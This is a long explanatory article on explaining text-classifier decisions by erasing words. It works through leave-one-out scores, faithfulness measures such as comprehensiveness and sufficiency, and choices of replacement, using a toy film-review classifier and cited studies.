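# Explaining a Text Classifier's Decision by Erasing Words

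## What does it mean to explain a classification by erasing words?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or positive and negative reviews. Erasure methods are techniques for explaining why a classifier gave a particular text its label. They remove words from the text, run the classifier again and compare the new output with the old one. If removing "wonderful" makes the classifier drop the label "positive", then "wonderful" mattered to that label. A large part of the appeal is that these methods don't require looking inside the classifier, since a modern one may hold billions of internal numbers with no explanation of what they mean.

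### From text to label

A text classifier splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens into numbers and combines these into a score for each category. With only two categories, a single score is enough, and researchers call it the logit. A logit *z* can be any real number, and the logistic function, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), converts it into a probability. A logit of 0, for example, becomes a probability of 0.5. To choose a label, a two-category classifier compares the probability with a threshold, usually 0.5, while a classifier with more categories picks the one with the highest score.

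The simplest example is logistic regression, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) covers in the same chapter as text classification. Each word has a fixed weight, and the logit is the sum of the weights plus a constant. Recent classifiers are far larger but end in a similar way. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter et al., 2026) works with classifiers built from language models, which the field now calls System One models. Such a model receives a document, a question and a list of possible answers. It returns a probability for each answer rather than writing text, and the answer with the highest probability is chosen.

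A small invented classifier makes the rest easier to follow. It labels film reviews, treats each word as one token, ignores commas, and calls a review positive when the probability exceeds 0.5. Its logit starts at −1 and changes as follows:

- plus 3 if "great" or "wonderful" is present (3 in all, even if both are there);
- plus 0.5 for "cast";
- minus 1 for "dull";
- nothing for any other word.

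The review is "great cast, wonderful music, dull plot". Its logit is −1 + 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.818 and the label "positive". Because the rule is known, anyone can check an explanation of this label against it, which nobody can do with a large neural network. The toy classifier differs from logistic regression only in its shared bonus, which either "great" or "wonderful" is enough to earn. Real reviews also tend to repeat praise, and this redundancy causes much of the trouble with erasure.

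### Taking words away

Erasure means deleting a token from the input or replacing it with something uninformative. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 existing methods, for images and tables as well as text, that explain models by simulating the removal of part of the input. According to the paper, these methods differ in only three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model behaviour to measure (such as the probability of a class or the size of the error), and how to summarise the effects of the many possible removals.

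Covert and colleagues also point out that this reasoning is old. John Stuart Mill called it the method of difference. If two cases differ in a single circumstance and the effect occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is part of the cause. The method suits software better than most of nature because a researcher can rerun a program with everything else held exactly fixed.

The comparison case, however, is a text that nobody wrote. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, stress that any claim about a word's importance refers, explicitly or implicitly, to an altered input in which something uninformative replaces the word. The claim "The word 'wonderful' was important" is therefore incomplete until one specifies that altered input. The toy classifier has no trouble with "great cast, music,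 dull plot", but a classifier trained only on ordinary prose might.

Early versions of the idea worked on tables and images. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko explained predictions from tabular data by comparing the model's prediction with its average prediction when one feature's value varies. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded an image classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the same picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) applied removal to documents and looked for a set of words instead of giving each word a number. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied it to neural text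 models in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erasing both whole words and single components of the network's internal representation. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues cite that paper as a source of their approach in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), where they look for more efficient ways to learn how a language model's output would change if any one token of a long prompt were missing. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares token masking with other methods on six language models.

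### Scores, sets and rewrites

People use the word "explanation" for three different products of all this, and it pays to keep them apart.

One kind of explanation is an attribution, a list of scores that measure how much each token supports or opposes the predicted label. For the toy review, a sensible list would give "cast" a small positive score, "dull" a negative one, and "music" and "plot" zero. The right scores for "great" and "wonderful" are less clear, because either word alone is enough to add the whole bonus.

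An explanation can also be a set of words. Martens and Provost define an explanation of a document's label as a set *E* that meets three conditions: every word in *E* occurs in the document, removing all of *E* changes the label, and removing only some of *E* does not. A set that meets the first two conditions is a decision-changing set, and the third makes it minimal. For the toy review, {"great", "wonderful"} meets all three. Without both words, the logit is −1.5, the probability is 0.182 and the label is negative. If either word stays, the logit is at least 1 whichever other words are removed, so the label stays positive and no other minimal set exists.

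Martens and Provost preferred sets of words for a practical reason. Their classifiers used vocabularies of tens of thousands to millions of words, and their main application was keeping advertisements off objectionable web pages. A manager who has to tell a website's owner why the system blocked a page can do little with thousands of non-zero scores. Even the highest scores don't show which combination of words produced the label. This second objection seems to me the stronger one because it also applies to short texts. A ranking of six tokens doesn't show that "great" and "wonderful" have to be erased together.

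Decision-changing sets also fail to explain some decisions. The toy classifier's logit is −1 with no words at all, so "negative" is its default label. The review "dull plot" has a logit of −2. Erasing "dull" raises the logit to −1, and erasing "plot" as well leaves it there, so no set of erased words changes the label. Martens and Provost accept this limitation and use their method only to explain why a document received the label of interest (for instance, "adult content"), because they consider explaining a default label a different task.

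Conversely, a sufficient subset is a set of words that preserves the label when all other words are erased. "Wonderful" is sufficient by itself, because keeping only that word gives a logit of −1 + 3 = 2 and a probability of 0.881.

The remaining product is a counterfactual edit, a small rewrite of the text made to learn how the output would change. An example is "weak cast, forgettable music, dull plot". The toy classifier gives this sentence a probability of 0.182, the same as when the two words of praise are missing, because it has no weight for "weak" or "forgettable". In a trained classifier the new words would probably count against the film, so the drop in probability would combine the effects of losing the old words and adding the new ones. A rewrite reads better than a sentence with missing words, but it shows the effect of replacing words rather than removing them.

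### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation can persuade people and still be wrong about the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model arrived at its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the prediction was correct, and treats pursuing plausibility for its own sake as an ethical problem.

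In the toy example, highlighting "wonderful music" gives a plausible explanation, but half of it is false because "music" contributes nothing. "Cast" looks neutral to any reader of English, yet it pushes the label towards positive. Real classifiers also use words in ways people don't expect. In one case from Martens and Provost, six words were together responsible for the label "adult content", and one of them was "welcome". An explanation trimmed to suit common sense would have left that word out. It looked like a mistake to them too, until they considered that such sites open by welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age.

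An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and takes it to be the model's actual reasoning. They also describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but none of the highlights would correctly explain the model's decisions. So an explanation isn't shown to be faithful by users liking it or performing better with it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because someone who could already tell what the model was doing would not need the explanation.

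Highlights that do not aim at faithfulness still have a legitimate use. Cheng and colleagues distinguish the text that influenced a model's answer from the text that is relevant to the question, and they explicitly set out to find the relevant text. They tested their method on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the supporting evidence. For 20 of 24 models, its top-ranked passage matched the marks more often than the top passage from one-at-a-time removal did. The advantage also appeared on questions that the model got wrong. This helps a person check an answer, but it is close to useless for finding out why the model went wrong, because a passage that supports the right answer need not have had any part in producing the wrong one.

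### Two numbers for faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and therefore loses something, and they ask for a matter of degree in place of a yes or no. The usual way of supplying degrees is itself a form of erasure. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences supporting each label, adopted two measures that remain standard. Let *x* be the full text, *r* the highlighted words, and *p* the probability of the label that the classifier gave to the full text. Then:

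comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, so lower is better. The name "sufficiency" is misleading because a high score means the highlighted words are not sufficient.

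In the toy example, removing "great" and "wonderful" lowers the probability from 0.818 to 0.182, so the comprehensiveness of that pair is 0.635 (computed before rounding). Keeping only "wonderful" raises the probability from 0.818 to 0.881, so its sufficiency is −0.063. The sufficiency is negative because the probability is higher with that one word than with the whole review, which also contains "dull".

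Many methods score every token instead of selecting a set, so DeYoung and colleagues treat the highest-scoring tokens as the highlighted words and average the results over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top half. Their results show that the method with better plausibility can have worse faithfulness. On film reviews, with a classifier that combined BERT (a pretrained language model) and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence), they compared attention weights, which the network assigns to tokens, with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. Attention weights matched the words people had marked more closely, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the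 best measures, and Hase and colleagues have since argued that texts with missing words can distort both.

It is also risky to report one of the two numbers without the other. Here are four possible highlights for the toy review:

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great, wonderful | 0.182 | 0.635 | 0.881 | −0.063 |
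| wonderful | 0.818 | 0 | 0.881 | −0.063 |
| music, plot | 0.818 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.549 |
| dull | 0.924 | −0.107 | 0.119 | 0.698 |

If we measure only sufficiency, "wonderful" is as good an explanation as the full pair. But it is no more comprehensive than "music" and "plot", two words that have no effect on the classifier's output, because removing "wonderful" changes nothing while "great" is still in the review.

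## How does leaving out one word at a time score its importance?

Leave-one-out scoring is the simplest way to turn erasure into an attribution. A word's score is the change in the classifier's output when that word alone is missing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the full text, and note the label it chooses and the probability of that label.
2. Erase one token and run the classifier again.
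3. Subtract the new probability of the original label from the old one. The difference is the token's leave-one-out score.
4. Restore the token and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next one.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the score as

score(*xᵢ*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *xᵢ*)

where *x* is the text, *xᵢ* is one of its tokens and *y* is the label the classifier chose for the full text. Subtracting in this order makes the score positive when the word supports the label. A text of *n* tokens needs *n* + 1 runs, so a review of 200 tokens needs 201. No run depends on the result of another, so a computer can process many of them at once, and with a small classifier the cost hardly matters.

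These are the results for the toy review "great cast, wonderful music, dull plot", which has a probability of 0.818 with no words removed. The last two columns use other scales, explained below.

| Erased word | Logit without it | Probability without it | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds | Relative change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
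| cast | 1 | 0.731 | 0.087 | 0.5 | 0.555 |
| wonderful | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| music | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 2.5 | 0.924 | −0.107 | −1 | −0.608 |
| plot | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The negative score for "dull" is correct, because the word counts against the label "positive", which the classifier chose despite it. The zeros for the irrelevant words "music" and "plot" are also correct. But "great" and "wonderful" also score zero, although together they decide the label.

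### Three scales for the same change

All three scales rank the words in a single text the same way, because on each scale a word scores higher the more the probability falls when that word is left out. The scales give different results when someone compares or averages scores from different texts.

A difference in probability is easy to read, but the same change in logit produces a smaller difference when the probability is near 0 or 1. "Cast" always adds 0.5 to the toy classifier's logit. Removing it lowers the probability by 0.087 in the full review, but by only 0.043 in the shorter review "wonderful cast", where the probability starts at 0.924.

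Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of a label are *p* / (1 − *p*), and their natural logarithm is the logit. Scored by the difference in logits, "cast" gets 0.5 in both reviews. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) uses this difference under the name "weight of evidence", with logarithms to base 2, and credits it to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008). The measure is still used outside text. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose estimated risk of default rises from 10% to 20% once the lender considers their revolving credit. The odds grow by a factor of 2.25, which gives a score of 0.81 with natural logarithms. A rise from 50% to 60% is also ten percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and scores 0.41.

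Li and colleagues used a third scale in 2016, the relative change in log-likelihood. Let *S* be −log *p* for the correct label, which is 0 when the model is certain of that label and grows as the probability falls. Let *S*′ be the same quantity after erasing the word. Their printed formula, averaged over examples, is

(*S* − *S*′) / *S*

The printed formula can't have produced the paper's tables. Erasing an important word lowers the probability and makes *S*′ larger than *S*, so the formula would give important words negative scores. Its scores also can't exceed 1, because *S*′ / *S* is never negative. But in the tables, important words have positive scores of up to 104, and all negative scores are above −1. Both facts fit the reversed formula, (*S*′ − *S*) / *S*, which has no upper limit and can't fall below −1. The toy table above uses this version.

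The larger problem is the division by *S*. When the model is already confident, *S* is close to zero, and dividing by it inflates the score. Take "wonderful" in two short reviews where no other word backs it up:

| Review | Probability with "wonderful" | Probability without it | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds | Relative change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful cast | 0.924 | 0.378 | 0.547 | 3 | 11.3 |
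| wonderful music, dull plot | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.612 | 3 | 5.8 |

The word plays the same role in both reviews, and removing it lowers the probability slightly less in the first. But its relative score is almost twice as high there, because the classifier's starting probability was higher. A fall from 0.99 to 0.35 gives a score of 104. If the probability started at 0.5, it would have to fall below one in 10³¹ to give the same score. A few sentences with starting probabilities close to 1 can therefore dominate a word's average score.

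### Which words mattered in film reviews

Li and colleagues applied their measure to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 film-review sentences labeled by people on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They trained three recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. The plain recurrent network had an accuracy of 0.453 on whole sentences. The LSTM, whose internal gates control what it retains, reached 0.501, and the bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions, reached 0.526. These results were competitive in 2016, but all three designs are now old.

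For each word, Li and colleagues averaged the scores over the test examples that contained it. These are some of the results:

| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 104 | 32 | 3.3 |
| dreadful | 44 | 32 | 6.2 |
| wonderful | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.021 |
| love | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

In all three networks, the highest scores went to words that plainly express an opinion, which is reassuring about both the networks and the method. Li and colleagues also concluded that the bidirectional LSTM was the most sensitive to such words and the plain network the least, and they suggested that the gates were the reason. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because a network that gives the correct label a higher probability will get higher scores on this scale even if its words have the same effect on the decision.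 Part of the gap between 104 and 3.3 may therefore come from confidence. Scores in log-odds would have helped to separate sensitivity from confidence.

The negative scores are useful in a different way. Li and colleagues scored the correct label instead of the predicted one, so a negative score means that the network came closer to the truth without the word. A list of the most negative words is then a list of words that misled it. The lowest score for the bidirectional LSTM was −0.90, which would correspond, for example, to a correct label rising from a probability of 0.1 to 0.79. Reading through the list, they found four patterns:

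- **An opinion word describes the film's content.** One favourable review praises a film that "evokes shame" among those involved in a conflict. "Shame" scored −0.84.
- **The context reverses the word's usual sense.** "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is high praise.
- **The opinion is hypothetical or ironic.** "Enjoying" scored −0.81 in a complaint that contains the words "i should be enjoying this".
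- **The sentence concedes a point before or after its main verdict.** "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which has a negative label.

Someone repairing the classifier could act on this list by collecting more training sentences with concessions or irony. The patterns don't cover every entry, though. "Captivating" scored −0.76 in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", a positive sentence that uses the word in its usual sense. A likely explanation is that, on a five-step scale, a word can count against the correct label by being too strong. The correct label here was "positive", and "captivating" may have pushed the network toward "very positive".

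### Words that back each other up

In the toy review, "great" and "wonderful" each score zero because erasing one while the other remains doesn't change the probability, even though erasing both lowers it by 0.635. The same thing happens whenever a text contains two sufficient reasons for one label, since deleting one leaves the other in place. Each word of praise may therefore score lower in a review that contains more of them.

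Leave-one-out scoring misses shared evidence when either word is enough, but counts it twice when the classifier needs both words, as with "not" and "bad" in "not bad". Suppose a different classifier gave the bonus of 3 only to reviews containing both "great" and "wonderful". Erasing either word would lose the whole bonus, so each would score 0.635. The two scores would add up to 1.27, which is twice the effect of erasing both words, even though a probability can't fall by more than 1.

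A word's score also depends on the exact wording of the rest of the text, so it can be a poor guide to the word's effect in a slightly shorter version. Feng and colleagues tested a neural question-answering model on the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", repeatedly removing the least important word. At one step "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score of all the words, and at the next it had the lowest.

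When a text repeats a fact, masking one copy can hide how much a model relies on that fact. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents that state the same fact more than once, for example in a chart and again in the text. They first masked the passage that human annotators had marked as the source of the answer, then masked every passage that stated the fact. Three of their four models read images of the pages. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, read plain text and answered 25 of these questions correctly with nothing masked. Of those answers, 76% stayed correct when the marked passage was masked, but only 20% did when every copy was masked. Across the four models, 41–56% of the correct answers depended on the fact in a way that masking one passage didn't reveal. The samples were small, and Yuan and colleagues made sure that a copy was always present,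 so these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs. To estimate that, they checked a standard benchmark and found an additional copy for about one question in five.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish two tests. Removing one passage tests whether that passage was necessary, while removing every copy of it tests whether the answer depended on the fact it states. Neither test can show which copy the model used. Likewise, erasing words from the toy review cannot establish that the bonus came from "great" rather than "wonderful", and the rule itself does not assign it to one word over the other.

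Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared leave-one-out scores with a trained predictor of relevant passages. On questions where deleting a single human-marked passage lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05, the two methods were almost equally good at ranking a marked passage first, with the predictor ahead by 1.2 percentage points with one language model and 4.6 with another. On the remaining questions, its lead grew to 20–30 points with the first model and 34–42 with the second. Some of those questions had redundant evidence, but the model could answer others without the document. For the latter, a low score for the marked passage correctly reflects the model's behaviour, even though it counts as a miss in this comparison.

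A low score is therefore ambiguous. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts leave-one-out scores to separate what a language model took from its prompt from what it learned in training. If a passage has less than an equal share of the total positive score, the method attributes its content mainly to training. But a passage repeated elsewhere in the prompt would also get a low score, and the method would wrongly attribute its content to training.

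Testing pairs of words would reveal the toy example's redundancy, but a text of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples. Practical methods for finding sets of words can therefore test only some of the possible combinations.

### Larger units and language models

Many classifiers split rare words into pieces, and a score for one piece means little to a reader. Erasing one piece can also leave a fragment that looks like a different word. It is usually better to erase all the pieces of a word together and give the word one score. Adding up separate scores for the pieces is not equivalent, because pieces can be redundant, just as words can.

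The same method works for whole phrases and sentences. A single run with the unit erased accounts for any redundancy among its words, but doesn't show which of them mattered. Adding up word scores is particularly unreliable on the probability scale. "Cast" and "dull" contribute independently to the toy logit, and their probability scores of 0.087 and −0.107 add up to −0.020, but erasing both together gives a score of −0.063. Their log-odds scores, 0.5 and −1, do add up to the joint score of −0.5.

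When the classifier is a language model, researchers also have to choose which output to measure. Cheng and colleagues take the model's raw scores for the next token, keep only those for permitted answers, and rescale them into probabilities that add up to 1. After each deletion, they measure the probability of the original answer, even if another answer has become more likely. In the toy review, erasing both words of praise lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.818 to 0.182, which raises the probability of "negative" to 0.818. Measuring only the probability of the most likely label would therefore show no change.

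If the model writes a free response, a common solution is to hold that response fixed and measure its probability under the model after each deletion. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use the difference in the log-probability of the whole response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* also scores the whole response, but instead of deleting the word, it averages over the tokens that could have taken its place. For classification, scoring the whole response can mix the label with its explanation. If a model writes "positive, because the music is wonderful", erasing "music" from the review may make the explanation much less probable without making the label less probable. Scoring only the token that states the label avoids this problem.

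### Fewer runs for long texts

One extra run per token takes a lot of computation when the classifier is a large language model and the text is a long report. Liu and colleagues combined several shortcuts, one of which reuses earlier calculations. Most language models process text from left to right, so the calculations for each token don't depend on later tokens. When the 50th sentence is deleted, the model can reuse its stored calculations for the first 49. This saves about half of the arithmetic in theory and made scoring about 1.6 times as fast in practice, with almost identical results.

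Another shortcut scores large units before small ones. In a document of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, scoring every sentence takes 50 deletions. Scoring the paragraphs first, and then only the sentences in the two highest-scoring paragraphs, takes 20, half of them on a much shorter text. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on one question-answering dataset, using a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training sets). Even when the overall correlation is high, the method can miss important text. If two paragraphs state the same decisive fact, both may score near zero, and the method will discard them without scoring their sentences.

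They also calculated the scores with smaller models from the same family. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion model, and even a 1-billion model reached 0.88. Combining shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times as fast, and the results still matched the large model's scores better than earlier approximations did. For explanation, though, using a small model is the riskiest shortcut, because the two models may differ on the cases someone wants to investigate, such as an error that only the large model makes.

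Work from 2025 and 2026 further reduces the computation needed. *PICASO* (2025) applies to state space models, which condense their input into a stored state. It combines the separately stored states of several passages, which speeds up the comparison of all the passages with all but one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) avoids repeated runs by learning how much weight to give each part of a model's attention. Methods based on erasure needed at least 32 runs for similar performance. Cheng and colleagues also use attention, in a predictor trained on leave-one-out scores from 44,747 questions. It adds 2–7% to the time of an ordinary run, while leave-one-out scoring takes 33–36 times as long. But the predictor often disagrees with the scores it was trained on, as the comparison above shows, so it is a poor substitute when those scores themselves are needed.

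Liaw and colleagues ask how few runs are needed to estimate all the leave-one-out scores. They replace deletion with a dial for each token, which runs from fully present to fully absent. Backpropagation, the standard technique for calculating how a network's output responds to small changes, gives the effect of turning each dial slightly, for all the dials at once. Repeating the calculation in random directions shows how these effects change as the dials turn further. The method then measures the tokens with the most uncertain estimates directly. For a permitted error *ε*, the number of evaluations is proportional to √log(1/*ε*) / *ε*, so halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many. For long texts, the number does not depend on length. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method restricted to the same kinds of measurement can do better by more than a constant factor.

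Their guarantee requires the output to respond smoothly to the dials and complicated joint effects to fade quickly. The method also needs access to the inside of the model, and each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run. So far, the evidence from real language models is limited to one question, tested on one small model with a prompt of 12 passages. Liaw and colleagues note that deleting each passage in turn may be faster in that case.

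## What should take the place of an erased word?

The toy classifier gives the same leave-one-out scores whether an erased word leaves a gap, a mask symbol or a word such as "music", because none of these changes its logit. A trained network has no input that is neutral by design. It produces an output for any replacement, even a symbol that never occurred in its training data, so the score depends partly on the replacement rule.

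### What the classifier receives

The review "wonderful music, dull plot" has a toy probability of 0.731. Erasing "wonderful" can mean any of the following:

| Replacement rule | What stands where "wonderful" stood | Effect on the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing; the text is now "music, dull plot" | Each moves forward one place |
| Mask or unknown symbol | A special symbol from the classifier's vocabulary | None |
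| Zero vector | A row of zeros instead of the numbers that represent the word | None |
| Blocked attention | "Wonderful" itself, but no other position can read it | None |
| Averaging | Each word that a language model considers likely there, in turn | None |

Deletion works with any classifier because it needs only the text, but it changes the position of later words and may leave the remaining text ungrammatical.

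A mask symbol keeps the other words in place. BERT learned during pretraining to guess words hidden behind such a symbol, but fine-tuning, the later training that turns it into a classifier, normally uses complete texts. The unknown symbol stands for words outside the vocabulary. If a model has no suitable symbol, people insert an ordinary character or string, which can change how the rest of the text splits into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes this problem in models that process DNA. The usual test replaces one letter of the sequence at a time with "N". DNABERT-2 groups letters into longer tokens, and each "N" can break up a group, so with 20 to 50 masked letters the model receives 1.28 to 1.67 times as many tokens as before. Its output then reflects the new segmentation as well as the lost information.

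Replacing an erased word with "zero" can mean different things. Some researchers set the numbers that represent the word to zero. Others replace the word with entry zero of BERT's vocabulary, the padding symbol that fills up short texts to a common length.

Blocked attention stops every position in a transformer from collecting information from the erased token. Transformers, the network design behind BERT and most current language models, use attention to pass information between positions. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses blocked attention because it leaves all tokens where they were and avoids splitting the text again. The dials of Liaw and colleagues can also work through the attention mask. The block has to apply from the first layer onward, because otherwise neighbouring positions will already contain information about the word. Blocking attention also requires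 access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell classifiers over the internet rarely give.

### Averaging over likely words

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Siwon Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with fixed replacements by erasing a comma. A classifier gave the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 for "positive". Replacing the second comma with the padding symbol lowered the probability to 0.890, which would suggest that the comma was evidence for "positive". Replacing it with the word "a" lowered the probability only to 0.977.

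Their alternative, input marginalization, tries many replacements and weights each by how likely it is in that position:

*p*(*y* | *x* without *xᵢ*) = Σ *q*(*w*) · *p*(*y* | *x* with *w* in place of *xᵢ*)

The sum is an average over the words *w* in the vocabulary, weighted by *q*(*w*), the probability that a language model, here BERT, assigns to *w* given the rest of the text. The token's score is the log-odds of the label for the original text minus the log-odds of this average.

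Suppose a language model proposes four words for the gap in "___ music, dull plot":

| Proposed word | Probability of the proposal | Toy probability of "positive" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.3 | 0.731 | 0.219 |
| wonderful | 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.073 |
| loud | 0.4 | 0.119 | 0.048 |
| forgettable | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.024 |

The products add up to 0.364, so averaging over the likely replacements for "wonderful" lowers the probability by 0.367, compared with 0.612 when the word is deleted. In natural log-odds, the word's score is 1.56 instead of 3. The averaged score is smaller because 40% of the likely replacements would receive the same bonus.

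BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, and each would need its own run of the classifier. Kim and colleagues therefore keep only words with a probability above 0.00001 and rescale their weights to add up to 1. One can also average over two erased words by using the language model to fill one gap and then the other, but the numbers of candidates multiply, so ten for each word require 100 runs.

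The tests mainly used film reviews, with an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT as classifiers. Words that people had tagged as neutral received an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with the padding symbol, which fits the complaint about the comma. In one review, "bit" softened "disappointing" and so counted against the label "negative". Only averaging detected this, because the plausible replacements included stronger words such as "very".

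The example with "bit" also shows that averaging changes what the score measures. Averaging compares a word with what a writer would probably have used instead, so it can give a score to a word that the classifier ignores. In the toy review "loud music, dull plot", the classifier predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.881. Averaging over the same four proposals lowers that to 0.636, so "loud" gets a score of 0.245 in favour of "negative". The toy classifier has no weight for "loud", so this score comes entirely from the words of praise among the proposals.

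Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, use the same average but subtract probabilities instead of log-odds. They imagine a classifier that labels every ungrammatical text "negative". It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" positive, but deleting almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and flips the label. Deleting words from a negative review would change nothing. The scores would then depend on grammar, regardless of what the words say about the film.

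Their best example is the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a fine-tuned RoBERTa (a model closely related to BERT) correctly labeled negative. Only their methods gave "forced" a high score. They drew 100 replacements for it from BERT. With "cold", "old" or "quiet", the probability of "negative" stayed at about 1. With "warm", "beautiful" or "wonderful", it fell below 0.001, even though "thoroughly condescending" was still in the sentence. The classifier's sensitivity to these words is striking, but I doubt that it shows how much "forced" contributed to the label. Neutral replacements did not change the label, so much of the score must come from adding praise.

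Harbecke and Alt also propose a second measure, the standard deviation of the classifier's output across the replacements. It describes how sensitive the classifier is to that position and does not depend on the original word. In the toy example, it is 0.300 whether the review began with "wonderful" or "loud".

On three tasks, Harbecke and Alt's scores differed considerably from those of plain deletion. Within a sentence, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammaticality makes sense, since deleting a word can change the correct answer on that task. But a low correlation doesn't show which scores are better, and Harbecke and Alt did not claim that it does.

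### The out-of-distribution objection

Hase and colleagues find the usual objection to masked texts incomplete. The objection is that a drop in performance could come from either the lost information or the strangeness of the input. If the question is why one particular trained model changed its output, these effects don't need to be separated, because replacing the words caused the change. A model that had learned to handle such texts might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

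Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect a word's importance to reflect what the model learned from its data. The model learned nothing from that data about out-of-distribution inputs, so its output on them depends heavily on the random seed, which determines the model's starting numbers and the order of its training examples, and on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that come from its design and training settings. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

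They illustrate this with a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word leaves the same input every time, a lone mask symbol, which never appeared in the dictionary. Suppose the classifier gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.9, and the word's score is how far that probability drops when the word is masked. If one training run happens to give the mask symbol 0.2 and another gives it 0.8, the word scores 0.7 in the first run and 0.1 in the second. The training data did not determine either score, and the two scores differ even though both classifiers give "wonderful" the same probability.

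A model's response to a mask is still a fact about that model, as Hase and colleagues grant, and it may matter to someone debugging the model. But the person reading "wonderful: 0.1" wants to know about the word, and in this example most of the difference between the scores comes from the mask symbol.

### Five rules compared

To find out which rules produce the strangest inputs, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on two datasets, SST-2 and SNLI, with ten random seeds each. SST-2 is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In SNLI, the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Since every rule removed the same tokens, they attributed differences in accuracy to the rule.

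Blocked attention and the mask symbol did best. The better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa on SNLI. The largest margins on SST-2 fell between those two figures. The zero vector was as much as 10.5 points worse than the mask symbol for BERT on SST-2, and deletion was as much as 4.7 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa on SST-2. Averaging was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

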